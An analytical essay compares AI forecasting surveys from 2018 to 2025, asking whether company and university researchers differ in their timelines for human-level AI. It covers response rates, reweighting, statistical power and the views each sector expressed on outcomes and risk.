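Outside researchers cannot improve on the published sector estimate by reanalysing the answers, because the team has not released individual-level data. It promised respondents privacy, and the population is small enough that people could be identified. Only the team can compare people who work solely for companies with people who work solely for universities, or check whether a few extreme answers affect the sector coefficient.

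## The surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024: sector, opinion and who replied

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey produced 1,714 usable forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), about six times as many as the 2019 survey. That should have been nearly enough to detect a moderate difference between company and university researchers' dates, but the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives no separate dates for the two sectors. It does report that the two groups differed little in how good or bad they expected HLMI to be, but a lot in how often they replied.

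### Three samples and their dates

In summer 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning the year before. The other half of the addresses went to a different survey. In October 2023 the team tried to reach every recent author from six venues: those two conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations, two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation, because a paid pilot group had replied substantially more often than an unpaid one.

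The team surveyed authors from the same six venues again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main figures.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Replies | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
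| 50% year for HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years from survey to that date | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| 50% year for full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The team first published the 2022 survey's date as 2059. Grace and colleagues attribute the later change to small corrections in the code and data cleaning. In 2024 the team dropped 472 of the 2,052 replies because it had invited those people by mistake. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the fall may look slightly larger than it was. The 15% leaves out addresses that didn't work, while the 10% is a share of all 19,874 addresses the team sent invitations to. With the addresses that didn't work included, the 2023 rate is 14%.

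The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The four venues added in 2023 don't explain this, because that year's respondents from the two original conferences and those who had published only at the new venues gave dates about three months apart. Grace and colleagues also compared people who got the fixed-probabilities framing in each year and, after setting aside the most extreme answers, found that the average wait for a 50% chance was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. Opinion was changing so fast that comparing company researchers from one year with academics from another would mostly measure the difference between the years.

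### No HLMI date by sector

The journal article has separate HLMI curves for region of undergraduate study, time in the field and number of citations, but none for sector. Grace and colleagues did check whether demographic factors, including working in industry or academia, were related to people's beliefs about when HLMI would arrive and how it would turn out. The article's only evidence on sector and timing is the general statement that most of these factors had no statistically significant association with the answers. The two exceptions they name are that women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and that people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

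Sector is not among the exceptions, so it presumably had no significant association with the date. Grace (2025) supports this reading in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods. She writes that, apart from gender, the main characteristic linked to a substantial difference in both response rate and opinion was having studied in Asia. Company researchers had the most unusual response rate of any group, so she would have had reason to name them too if their opinions had also differed much. But neither the article nor the post gives a coefficient or an interval for sector, and a non-significant result means little without them.

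The check was probably also small. The team looked up public information on a random sample of 369 respondents. About 62% of all respondents gave a usable HLMI forecast. The same share of the sample would be 228 people, close to the 229 in the chart by citation count, which relies on the same kind of information. If 18% of the people with usable forecasts worked in industry (an estimate explained below), the team compared about 42 company researchers with 186 others.

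The table shows what such a comparison could have detected, and what the full samples could have. It assumes an 18% industry share throughout and the same spread in individual answers as in 2016, 1.2 on the logarithmic scale. The standard error from 2019 implies nearly the same spread, 1.26.

| Forecasts compared | Company researchers | Others | Standard error | Gap detectable four times out of five |
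|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, the 369 sampled respondents | 42 | 186 | 0.205 | academics wait 78% longer |
| 2022, all respondents | 84 | 377 | 0.145 | academics wait 50% longer |
| 2023, all respondents | 314 | 1,400 | 0.075 | academics wait 23% longer |

With the sampled respondents, the team would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting a 22% gap. A sector comparison in 2016 would have had at least as good a chance, although the 2023 survey had nearly eight times as many respondents. Using all the 2023 forecasts raises the chance to about three in four. If academics expected a wait 19% longer, as the 2019 regression estimated, the full 2023 sample would have been more likely to show it than any earlier survey.

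This comparison may still be possible. The team has released anonymised answers, and AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with open-source code, in December 2024. The comparison requires a record of where each respondent worked. It also requires care with respondents who think that HLMI will never come, whose answer the team entered as 100 million years. That number does no harm when the analyst averages probabilities, because the person's curve stays near zero for centuries. It would do a lot of harm in a regression on the logarithm of waiting time. If one respondent in a hundred answered "never" and the rest typically expected 30 years, the "never" answers would raise the spread of the logged answers from 1.2 to about 1.9, and the regression would lose much of its power. Capping answers at, say, 1,000 years would largely solve the problem.

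Forecasts broken down by sector for both 2022 and 2023 would also help to explain any gap between company and university researchers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT after the 2022 survey had closed. If company researchers expected HLMI earlier because they had seen unreleased systems, the gap should have narrowed between summer 2022 and October 2023, as outsiders saw more. If the gap came from a lasting difference in outlook, it should have stayed about the same relative to the number of years researchers expected to wait for HLMI. The full 2022 sample was too small to measure a gap precisely, but a large narrowing might have been visible.

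### The effect of region in 2023

The 11-year difference by region gives a sense of how large a sector gap might be. Of the 1,609 respondents with a known region, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. If the overall wait of 24 years is roughly the weighted average of the two groups, people who had studied in Asia expected to wait about 17 years and the others about 28. The ratio of the two waits is about 1.6, close to the 1.64 for North America against Asia in 2019 and well below the 2.5 from the 2016 curves.

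As in 2016, regional differences could distort a simple comparison of company and university researchers. Each 10-percentage-point difference in the share who had studied in Asia would create a gap of about 1.1 years between the two groups' estimates. The published tables do not give the regional mix of each sector.

### Slightly more optimism in industry

The article does give sector results for the question about consequences. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The table shows the median probability that each group gave to each outcome. The columns need not add up to 100%, because each median is calculated separately.

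| Long-run effect of HLMI | Industry | Academia | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Company researchers gave somewhat higher probabilities to the two good outcomes and the same probabilities to the other outcomes. The article gives neither the number of people in each sector nor confidence intervals for the medians, so the difference may be due to chance. Region may also explain some of the difference, because people from Asia gave higher probabilities to good outcomes too and the table does not adjust for region.

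Medians are a poor measure of differences of this size. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5%, 10% or 15%, and the median stays at one of these values until it jumps to the next. The industry median of 12.75% is probably the midpoint between two different middle answers, with half of the company researchers below it and half above. The academic median of 10% means that no more than half of the academics gave a number above 10%. These medians are compatible with 50% of company researchers and 49% of academics answering above 10%, which is almost no difference, but also with 50% and 30%, which is a considerable one.

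The article's table of medians also conflicts with another table in the same appendix. The other table shows that, among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 41% gave more than 10% to an extremely good outcome and 71% gave more than 10% to an extremely bad one. The group's median should therefore be at most 10% for the good outcome and above 10% for the bad one. The table of medians, which also groups people by how much they had thought about the subject, puts them at 15% and 5%. Unless the two tables divide people differently, at least one contains a mistake. The mistake may not affect the figures for industry and academia, but a difference of 2.75 points in a table with this problem deserves little weight.

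Even if company researchers are more optimistic than university researchers about the outcomes of HLMI, they do not necessarily expect it sooner. In the 2019 regression, people who expected better outcomes did not give noticeably earlier dates.

### The same median risk of extinction

Respondents also estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person got one of three versions of the question: a general one about future AI advances, one about people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and one about the next 100 years. The 2023 median was 5% in both industry and academia. It was 10% for people who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

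Grace uses the sector result to answer critics who suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation named the survey team's organisations, and some of these have links to the AI safety community, which works to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Grace thinks company researchers are probably more likely than academics to recognise these names. If that recognition had drawn in many worried people and produced the high figures, academics should have given a much lower risk than company researchers, but the median was at least 5% in both sectors.

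This is a reasonable argument against the claim that the 5% comes only from a biased sample. It is weaker evidence that the two sectors agree, because groups with the same median can have different distributions. A group's median can be 5% whether 30% or 49% of its members put the risk at 10% or higher.

Small shifts in opinion can make these medians jump. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of the people who got that question answered at least 10%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% did so across all three versions. This rise of about four percentage points was enough to double the median because it moved the middle respondent from the cluster at 5% to the cluster at 10%. If the two sectors had differed by the same four points in 2023, their medians would have been equal or differed by a factor of two, depending on where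 the middle respondent fell.

The share of each group whose estimates are above a fixed probability, such as 10%, would be more informative than the median for comparing sectors. Portfolio's 2024 figures of this kind combine all respondents, of whom 51% gave a risk of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

### Company researchers replied about half as often

To check for nonresponse bias in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The largest difference was in employment, with people who worked in industry 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

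The 61% compares two groups' shares of company researchers, so it is not itself a response rate. To turn it into one, suppose that a share *s* of nonrespondents worked in industry. The share among respondents is then 0.61 × *s*. There were 2,778 respondents and 18,459 − 2,778 = 15,681 nonrespondents, so

industry response rate = (0.61 × s × 2,778) / (0.61 × s × 2,778 + s × 15,681) = 1,695 / 17,376 = 9.8%.

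The unknown share of nonrespondents who worked in industry, *s*, cancels out, so a company researcher's chance of replying was about 10%. The rate for everyone else does depend on *s*. The article doesn't state the share, but in 2019 32% of nonrespondents had no academic post, so 30% is a plausible assumption. If so, company researchers made up 18% of respondents (about 508 people) and 28% of everyone invited (about 5,212), and 2,270 of the 13,247 people outside industry replied, which is 17%.

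The 61% is estimated from samples, and with a 30% industry share among nonrespondents its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 78%. That puts the industry response rate between 8% and 12%, so chance is unlikely to explain the lower rate. The figures are close to those for 2019, when about 13% of people without an academic post replied, compared with 22% of people with one. In both surveys, people outside academia were a little over half as likely to reply as academics.

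The article's abstract states that "most groups responded at similar rates". This is a fair summary for the survey's main results, but it would be misleading for a comparison between sectors, because response rates differed more by sector than by any other characteristic.

### How much the headline date would change

If company researchers expected HLMI sooner, the survey's date would be slightly too late, because it includes too few of them. A standard correction is to reweight the answers, counting each company researcher's answer for more so that the group's weight matches its share of the people invited. With the 30% assumption, the industry share would rise from 18% to 28%. If company researchers expected HLMI 10 years sooner than the others, this would move the 50% year earlier by roughly 0.10 × 10 = 1 year, from 2047 to 2046.

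| Assumed industry share among nonrespondents | Industry share among respondents | Industry share among everyone invited | Response rate outside industry | Change in the 50% year if the gap is 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 19% | 16% | 0.7 years |
| 30% | 18% | 28% | 17% | 1.0 years |
| 40% | 24% | 38% | 18% | 1.3 years |

These figures are approximate, because the team averages whole probability curves, and the year when the average curve reaches 50% does not shift exactly in proportion to the weights. They are still accurate enough to show the size of the effect, which depends little on the assumed share.

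A 10-year gap between the sectors is also large when the overall expected wait is 24 years. If academics expected to wait 19% longer than company researchers, as the 2019 estimate suggests, company researchers would expect to wait about 21 years and academics about 25. Reweighting would then bring the date forward by less than five months. For reweighting to produce a five-year change, like the one between the 2023 and 2024 results, the gap would have to be about 50 years, which is impossible when the average wait is about half that.

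Correcting for the lower response rate of people from Asia has an effect of similar size. If 39% of respondents had studied in Asia and people from there were 84% as likely to reply as the average person, they made up about 46% of the people invited. Multiplying that gap of seven percentage points by the 11-year difference in forecasts gives a shift of 0.8 years, again towards an earlier date. Even if both corrections applied in full and region and sector were unrelated, the 50% year would move by less than two years, to about 2045.

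### Whether the company researchers who replied were typical

Reweighting assumes that the company researchers who replied think like those who didn't. If they don't, giving their answers more weight corrects the mix of sectors in the sample but not the estimate of company researchers' opinion. Suppose that the 10% of company researchers who replied expected to wait 24 years on average, the same as academics, and that the other 90% would have said 14 years. The true industry average would be 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 14 = 15 years. The survey would show no gap between the sectors when the real gap was nine years, and reweighting would not reveal it. The error in the headline date would be smaller, about two and a half years, because company researchers are only 28% of the population.

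Nonresponse could also bias the academics' estimates, since 83% of them did not reply. The error in the gap between industry and academia depends on whether nonrespondents differ from respondents more in one sector than in the other. Industry has more room for such an error because its response rate was 10%, compared with 17% for academics.

Grace gives several reasons to think that opinions had little influence on who took part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. The median estimate of extinction risk was still 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These points were meant to address a worry about extinction risk, and they do so fairly well, but they are less reassuring about dates. Readers could not tell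 from the invitation that the survey would ask about risk, but they could tell that it would ask for predictions. A company researcher who may not discuss future products, or who thinks such predictions are worthless, could decline for that reason.

There is little direct evidence on why people decline to take part. In 2024 the team added a link that nonrespondents could use to explain their decision, but only 12 of the nearly 20,000 people who received invitations did so. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down, or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

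Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents answer differently. For the sector question, the team could offer the larger payment to a random sample of company researchers. If their response rate rose from 10% to 30% and their average date hardly changed, the company researchers who don't normally reply would probably have similar views to those who do. The standard payment may also contribute to the imbalance, since $50 probably matters less to someone with a company salary than to a PhD student.

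### Researchers missing from the invitation list

Nonresponse is a separate problem from coverage, which concerns people who were never invited. The team can invite only people who publish at the six venues. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because those companies publish less and less at these venues. Reweighting by sector cannot correct this, since the weights come from the list of people invited.

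If frontier companies still published freely, the overall date would probably be modestly earlier. For example, if this raised their staff from 3% to 10% of the sample, and those staff expected HLMI in 5 years while everyone else expected it in 18, the overall date would be about 0.07 × 13 = 0.9 years earlier.

The sector gap would change more, even if no researcher changed their estimate. If frontier staff are a sixth of the company researchers in the sample, the industry average is about 16 years and the gap to academics is about two years. If they were two fifths, the industry average would be about 13 years and the gap about five.

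A fall in publications would also distort comparisons over time. If the companies with the earliest expectations publish less each year, the "industry" group gradually loses the people who differ most from academics, and the gap between sectors may appear to shrink even as it grows. This would affect the 2024 survey most, so estimates by sector from all three surveys would need to label frontier companies separately to show whether the gap had changed.

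## Three surveys with other samples: conference attendees, language researchers and a broad 2024 poll

Other teams surveyed AI researchers in 2018, 2022 and 2024, using different samples and questions. None of them published separate dates for human-level AI from company and university researchers. The 2018 survey asked people for dates and for their employer, but the team did not compare dates by employer. The 2022 and 2024 surveys found differences between the sectors, some large, but did not ask for dates.

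### Conference attendees in 2018

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people who attended three conferences in summer 2018. Two were held back to back in Stockholm, one on machine learning and one on AI in general. The third, in Prague, was about human-level AI and included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers approached attendees at random and collected 406 email addresses. The questionnaire was completed by 164 people, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. The paper gives completion rates of 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague, but its own counts (119 of 286 and 45 of 120) give 42% and 38%, which would mean the two groups responded at similar rates.

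The questions were about "human tasks", meaning all the different tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of them, and expected the share to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered the whole range, so the medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed.

Respondents then estimated how many years it would take for each of five scenarios to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In three of them, AI systems could collectively do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. In the other two, a single "broadly capable" system could do 90% or 99% of those tasks to the same standard. The single system that can do 99% of tasks is the closest to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although this scenario has no condition about cost and only requires the system to match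 a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance within 50 years, or by 2068.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each person's waiting time on job role, region of residence, conference and gender. The table shows their coefficients as ratios of waiting times, on the assumption that they used natural logarithms.

| Scenario | Median wait for a 50% chance | Prague against Stockholm attendees | Academics against founders | Academics against engineers |
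|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 10 years | 0.69 | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 25 years | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 32.5 years | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 50 years | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 50 years | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

For every scenario except the easiest, people at the Prague conference expected to wait about half as long as people in Stockholm. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the p-values for those four scenarios are all 0.002 or lower. The AGI conference attendees whom Müller and Bostrom polled in 2012 and 2013 also gave earlier dates than other experts, though by a smaller margin.

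Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that the Prague group was less uncertain, because the gap between the years its members gave for a 10% and a 90% chance was shorter. The gap was shorter mostly because their dates were earlier. For the hardest scenario, the Prague group's gap was 47% as long as the Stockholm group's and its wait for a 50% chance was 46% as long, so the two groups were about equally unsure relative to the time they expected to wait.

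The questionnaire asked for each person's name, employer and job title. The team used the job titles to sort people into six roles (graduate student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive and founder) but left employers out of the regression, and the paper does not state how many respondents worked for companies. The roles are a rough substitute for sector. Academics work at universities, and most founders and engineers presumably work at companies, but a "researcher" could work at either.

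The last two columns of the table show no consistent pattern. Academics expected a longer wait than founders or engineers in five of the ten comparisons and a shorter wait in the other five. The estimates are very imprecise. For the hardest scenario, the p-value of the comparison with founders implies a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 for the ratio of academics' expected wait to founders', so academics' wait could be anywhere from less than half as long to about twice as long.

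The regressions also leave out people who thought a scenario would never happen. The team counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of the 164 respondents gave at least one such answer. If these sceptics were mostly academics, leaving them out would make academics' estimates look closer to those of company staff than they are.

In the 2018 survey, people living in Asia expected to wait between 1.5 and 1.9 times as long as people living in North America, depending on the scenario. The 2016 and 2019 results point the other way, but they compare people by where they studied, and those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and works in California counts as Asian in one analysis and North American in the other. The groups are small, and the paper gives no standard error for the 2018 comparison. Even so, the direction of a group difference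 can depend on how people are assigned to groups.

In one part of the survey, the team asked for the probability of several events that might happen within three years, such as OpenAI's program beating a professional team at the video game Dota 2. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. The team treated such certainty as a mistake unless the person had inside information, which company employees are the most likely to have. The outcomes are now known, so a breakdown by employer would show whether company employees forecast better than outsiders. However, respondents had to give their names, which may have made employees with confidential knowledge more cautious.

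### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May–June 2022 survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The analysis covers 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Of these, 73% worked in academia, 22% in industry, and 4% in non-profit organisations or government. All were volunteers; 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States.

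Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. They did not estimate dates. The three statements in the table most relevant to human-level AI concern scaling (making systems larger and giving them more data and computing power) and AGI, which the team deliberately left undefined. The overall figures come from the 2023 peer-reviewed version, and the sector figures come from the 2022 paper.

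| Statement | All respondents who agreed | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP, given resources that could exist this century | 17% | not given | not given |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | not given | not given |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | not given | not given |
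| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 77% | 82% | 58% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 85% | 68% |

The papers print sector figures for only the last two statements and refer readers to a website for other breakdowns. They also list the ten strongest correlations between respondents' characteristics and their answers. Three involve sector, all with answers to statements about the influence of firms or about other disciplines. The weakest correlation on the list is 0.19, so sector's correlation with answers to the statements on scaling and AGI can be no stronger than that.

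This limit still allows a considerable gap. In a sample with 22% company researchers, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of roughly 20 percentage points on the statement about steps towards AGI. The results are therefore compatible with agreement from 73% of company researchers and 53% of everyone else, but also with no difference. With about 240 academics and 70 company researchers, the gap would have to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant.

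In the peer-reviewed version, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that academics are probably over-represented, which matters for questions about scaling because the field associates that approach with industry. The main result on scaling would probably hold with a different mix of respondents. The widest gap that the list of correlations allows is about 29% agreement with the statement among company researchers and 14% among others. Even with that gap, if companies had supplied half of the sample, overall agreement would have risen only from 17% to about 22%, still less than half of the 47% that respondents had predicted.

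Even breaking down the answers to these statements by sector would not have shown how timelines differ between sectors. A researcher could believe that recent models are a significant step towards AGI but not expect it until 2150, or reject the statement about scaling because they expect a new method to produce human-level AI by 2040.

### The poll that Tech Brew reported in April 2025

A team at University College London polled 4,260 researchers. Cian O'Donovan, Sarp Gurakan, Xiaomeng Wu, Jack Stilgoe and six others published the survey report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*, on 25 March 2025. A later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), describes the methods and gives more results by sector. Tech Brew covered the poll in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

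The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team found authors through a large online archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review) because people in companies and the public sector use it too. It invited 99,516 authors of papers on AI, including social scientists and researchers who apply AI in other fields, and offered no payment. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and 5.3% finished it. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry, government or the public sector, which the published breakdown combines.

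The question closest to human-level AI was whether AGI is inevitable. Of all respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. O'Donovan and colleagues do not break these answers down by sector. Tech Brew notes that the question mentioned no timeline. Tech Brew defines AGI as a system that performs at least as well as humans at most tasks, but the survey did not define the term, so respondents may have had something else in mind.

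The team did compare sectors on other questions. For the last four rows of the table, the researchers hand-coded answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

| Answer | Mainly university researchers | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should train models only on material whose creators have given explicit permission | 47% | 43% |
| Most worried about hype | 4% | 7% |
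| Most worried about jobs | 7% | 9% |
| Most worried about the environment | 2% | 0% |
| Most worried about existential risk | about 3% | about 3% |

The last row comes from *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam, who did most of the team's coding and reports that the share was consistent between academia and industry. The share counts people by their top worry, so it would leave out someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% but worries more about misinformation. Academia and industry also had the same median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked for a probability.

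O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors on training data. If about 700 of the 980 respondents outside universities worked for companies, the four-point gap has a 95% interval from roughly zero to eight points. Tech Brew's account suggests a clearer contrast, with 25% of people in the AI industry willing to let companies train on any publicly available data, against 20% of the British public, and academics agreeing with the public. The later paper puts the share among all respondents at one in four. If that and the 25% industry figure are right, the academic share must also have been close to 25%.

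Company researchers were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their greater concern about hype is more surprising. Among all respondents, 10% of those who doubted that AGI is inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it inevitable. A likelier explanation than greater scepticism about AGI is that people in companies see exaggerated sales claims at close range. These results don't support the idea that company researchers in general are especially convinced that AGI is coming. The exact strength of the hype result is uncertain because the paper prints the same p-value, 0.00002, for hype, for the environment and for an unrelated comparison about privacy, which looks like a copying error.

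O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left out forecasts. They object that surveys like those of AI Impacts treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. The first objection is fair, since expertise in building AI systems is not expertise in prediction. The second is weaker because the AI Impacts forecasts range from a few years to never, though quoting a single date hides this.

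The decision also meant that researchers missed their best opportunity so far to measure the gap between company and university estimates. With 3,280 university researchers and 700 company researchers, and the same spread of answers as in 2016, a single question about HLMI would have measured the gap with a standard error of about 0.05. That would have been enough to detect a 15% difference in waiting times four times out of five.

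### Attitude gaps and forecast gaps

All the differences between company and university researchers that the 2022 and 2024 teams published are in what the two groups approve of, want or worry about, not in what they expect to happen or when. The largest, 24 percentage points, is over whether private firms have too much influence. Company researchers answering that question are judging their own employers, so the two groups could disagree about it even if every respondent expected human-level AI in the same year.

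Still, attitudes can be linked to beliefs about the technology. In the 2022 survey, people who thought firms had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale (a correlation of 0.43). In the 2024 poll, people who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If company and university researchers differ in their attitudes, they might therefore also differ in their forecasts. But neither survey measured how attitudes relate to forecasts, so the size of that difference, and even its direction, is unknown.

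In 2022, the correlation between working in industry and thinking that firms have too much influence was −0.25. Suppose that critics of firms also expected HLMI later, with a correlation of 0.2 between that opinion and the logarithm of waiting time. If this were the only connection between sector and dates, the correlation between working in industry and logged waiting time would be −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05. With 22% of the sample in industry and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the logged answers, researchers outside industry would expect to wait about 16% longer than company researchers.

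The correlation could just as well be negative, since people who expect HLMI soon may be the most alarmed that a few firms control it. With a correlation of −0.2, the same 24-point attitude gap would come with a wait about 14% shorter outside industry, and with a correlation of zero there would be no forecast gap. The closest published evidence is the 2019 regression, which showed no clear link between optimism and forecast dates.

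## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: repeated forecasts from company and academic experts

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The same experts give forecasts about once a month, and many questions concern the next few years, so the team can compare the answers with what happens. Surveys of conference authors reach mostly different people each time, and the forecasts in those surveys are for dates too far away for anyone to check yet.

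*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, or waves, and reports no systematic difference between the forecasts of people in industry and those of the computer scientists, economists and policy researchers on the panel. The groups are small enough that the study could have missed a moderate gap, and accuracy scores for each group do not appear to have been published yet.

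### Who is on the panel

The team wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it chose people for their prominence. For computer science, it listed highly cited AI researchers of different ages and researchers who had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. For industry, it listed people who had contributed to the most advanced AI models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money. It also listed leading economists and research staff at policy institutions, and let the people it invited recommend others.

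By the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions) and about 1,400 members of the US public.

| Expert group | Panelists | Composition | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors; others include PhD students and staff of research institutes | 7,100 |
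| Industry professionals | 76 | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia; 21 linked to other leading AI companies or models | 9,100 |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors | 2,200 |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Mostly staff of think tanks and policy centres | not given |

The citation figure for industry covers only the 59% of the group with available data.

The team sorts people by the main employer they name when they enrol, so a computer scientist invited for her academic papers counts as an industry professional if she now works at an AI company. This makes the industry group a reasonable stand-in for company researchers, but university staff are spread over the other groups, and the economists include more professors than the computer scientists do. The closest equivalent to the sector gap in the conference-author surveys is the difference between the industry professionals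 and the computer scientists, although some of the computer scientists work outside universities.

Company staff were again the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 people on the full industry list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 8.5% for the computer science and economics lists and 11% for the policy list. These rates are based on the list a person came from, not the group the team later assigned them to. The industry rate may be too low, because the team drew random samples from some of its larger sources and may not have written to everyone.

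People at the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of the respondents in the first wave. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both by reweighting, which raised the laboratories' share to 16%. The typical forecast did not change, and the largest shift was about 0.4 standard deviations. As in the conference-author surveys, reweighting helps only if the laboratory staff who joined think like those who declined.

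### Few differences between the expert groups

Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly means faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons (six pairs for each forecast), 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, which they describe as similar to what chance would produce.

Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. Finding 32 is only weak evidence of a real difference, because the comparisons are far from independent. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, with several dates and percentiles for each, and the same people answered most of them. One unusual group of respondents could produce a dozen significant results at once. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

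The total also combines all six pairs. Industry professionals and computer scientists account for 68 of the 408 comparisons, but the total does not show how many of the 32 were among them, or which group expected faster progress. Murphy and colleagues do comment on one question, whether AI will solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. In summer 2025 all the expert groups gave similar answers for 2027, 2030 and 2040.

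Murphy and colleagues conclude that their results raise doubts about the popular belief that AI company employees are more optimistic about rapid gains. They add that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power, and a calculation shows how much less. They measure differences with Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random member of one group gives a higher forecast than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It is 0 when the groups answer alike and 1 when every member of one group is above every member of the other. If two groups do not differ, the standard error is approximately

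SE = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (3 × n₁ × n₂)) = √(153 / 17,328) = 0.094

for two groups of 76. A difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.26, to be detectable four times out of five. The table compares this threshold with other differences. The first row converts the 2019 regression estimate, assuming bell-shaped answers on a logarithmic scale with a spread of 1.2.

| Difference | Cliff's δ |
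|---|---|
| Academics wait 19% longer for human-level AI (2019 estimate) | 0.08 |
| Experts against superforecasters, average over the panel's questions | 0.10 |
| Experts against the public, average over the panel's questions | 0.16 |
| Smallest difference reliably detectable between industry professionals and computer scientists | 0.26 |
| Experts against the public, share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030 | 0.29 |
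| Experts against superforecasters, share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 0.37 |

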